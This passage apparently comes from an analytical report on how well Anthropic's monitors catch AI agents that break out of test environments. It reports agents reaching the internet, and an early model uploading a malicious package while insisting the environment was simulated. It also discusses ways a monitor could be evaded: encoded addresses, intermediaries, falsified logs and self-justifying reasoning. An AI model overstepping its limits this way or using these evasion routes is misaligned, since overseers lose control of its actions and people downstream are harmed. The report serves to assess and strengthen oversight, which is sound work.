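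That search missed a fourth incident, a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. An AI agent had helped find the relevant transcripts, and it overlooked a set that also had internet access. Staff found that set, which included the break-in, in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Reading the 141,006 transcripts more carefully could not have uncovered the break-in, because it was not among them.

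Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. These included all those from its Frontier Red Team, many evaluations outside cybersecurity, reinforcement learning environments and sub-agent logs. The first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, to Claude for review. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

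As in any cascade, the second stage could not find anything in the 471.8 million transcripts that the first had cleared. The first stage could have missed an agent that encoded an address or reached the internet through an intermediary inside the test environment. The second possibility is realistic, because OpenAI's models escaped through a flaw in a service that supplied software packages. A missing or falsified record could also have removed the signs. The first stage checked only for internet access, so the search provides little evidence about harm that stayed inside the company, such as deleted jobs.

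Finding the four known incidents again is a weak test of the search. They weren't a random sample of all incidents, since they all came from evaluations built by the same partner. Anthropic also knew what they looked like when it designed the search. Even with a random sample, finding four out of four would only support the claim that the search catches at least 47% of incidents.

Random checks of the cleared transcripts couldn't settle the matter either. If the company read 141,500 of them and found nothing, it still couldn't rule out as many as 10,000 incidents among the rest at the 5% level. Comparing the transcripts with network logs would be more efficient, because the company could use the logs to find runs that had outside connections but were cleared by the first stage.

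Claude's review of the 9.2 million transcripts could also have missed incidents. Anthropic tested several newer monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. One kind, which reads an agent's reasoning to look for sabotage and recklessness, missed the attack in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The model had insisted in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, and the monitor accepted this. Claude did identify the attack in the large search, but a reviewer that gives weight to an agent's explanation can still clear cases where the agent has justified a harmful action to itself.

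The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that a company's legal duty to report an incident begins only when the company knows about the incident, so weak monitoring also delays reporting.

### Changes to the monitor and its filters

Developers change their monitors often, and a loss of recall is much harder to notice than a drop in false alarms. Suppose a new filter in the running example removes 5,100 of the 9,100 false alarms but also 200 of the 900 correct flags. Recall falls from 90% to 70%, but the filter looks like a success because reviewers have less than half as much to read and precision rises from 9% to 15%.

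According to the April update, Anthropic regularly changed its second-stage filters without measuring the effect on recall. Charnock and colleagues cite the August report for the same practice, which they describe as occasional. Both accounts show that Anthropic had no measurement that would reveal a drop in recall, but neither shows that a drop occurred.

The company did test one larger change, letting its prompt-and-response monitor reason before giving a verdict. Every row of the table except the last shows the share of harmful cases flagged.

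| Test | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Attack strategies by a METR tester, medium effort | 5 of 10 | 7.5 of 10 |
| The METR tester's best strategy | About 0% | About 0% |
| Real transcripts of reckless or insecure behaviour | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Minimal-LinuxBench, where the agent achieved its harmful aim | 70% | 93% |
| MonitorBench Hard | 90% | 87% |
| MonitorBench Hard, after 200,000 harmless tokens | 68% | 63% |
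| MonitorBench Hard, between two such stretches | 5% | 32% |
| Internal traffic flagged | 0.3% | 1% |

Three of these detection rates rose, one stayed the same and three fell slightly, though the declines could easily be chance. The gain on Minimal-LinuxBench, which has 69 cases, is too large to be easily explained by chance. But the new monitor flags about three times as much traffic, so some of the gain may come from flagging more of everything. The METR tester had also developed most of the attacks against the old monitor, which favours the new one. Neither version caught the best attack strategy, so an average over the tests would not show the most serious weakness. Anthropic considers the test with harmless text on both sides less realistic than the others, because in practice the monitor runs many times during a long transcript.

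Outside assessors could repeat such tests after each change. Charnock and colleagues propose embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. To check coverage, they could send agent traffic through the live pipeline and examine the rules that exempt some of it. To test accuracy, they could attack the running monitors. They could also count how many flagged trajectories the filters discard and measure how long the rest wait for review.

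The paper's examples include reviewing flagged trajectories to find false positives, but not randomly sampling cleared ones to find misses. An assessor with this much access could do both. Sampling the trajectories that the filters discard would be especially useful, because harmful cases should be far more common among them than in traffic that was never flagged.

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such assessments, but the work so far has been limited. METR tested only part of the monitoring at Anthropic, and its published account does not mention assessing how staff escalate and review flags. The investigation at OpenAI covered roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. It took six days on site and cost about $400,000 in model usage. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least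 every quarter, because findings go out of date as companies change their systems.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, has shown how an outsider can test an update to a monitor. In a two-week pilot, it inserted synthetic attacks into real coding trajectories and tried them on the classifier that approves actions in Claude Code's auto mode. It shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, which then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo retested the classifier on attacks it had withheld from Anthropic.

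On the held-out attacks, the new version caught about half of those that the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Across the shared and held-out sets together, misses fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the changes work on new attacks and not just on the ones it had been shown. The held-out result supports that, but the combined 7% may understate the miss rate on new attacks, because it includes attacks that Anthropic had used to improve the classifier. If the old version also missed 12% of the held-out attacks, the new one would miss about 7.8% of them.

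Whether such an update helps depends on how many attacks the old version missed. At the same rates of gain and loss, the monitor in the running example would catch 50 of the 100 attacks it had missed and miss 18 of the 900 it had caught, leaving 68 misses. If the old version had missed fewer than about 4% of attacks, the update would increase the number of misses. These figures leave out false alarms, so some of the improvement could come from blocking more actions of every kind.

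Anthropic warns that the 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses. A held-out set from the same team may resemble the shared attacks more than another team's would. The held-out set also becomes less useful each time the developer adjusts the classifier in response to its results, so testing later updates will require new attacks, preferably from different people.
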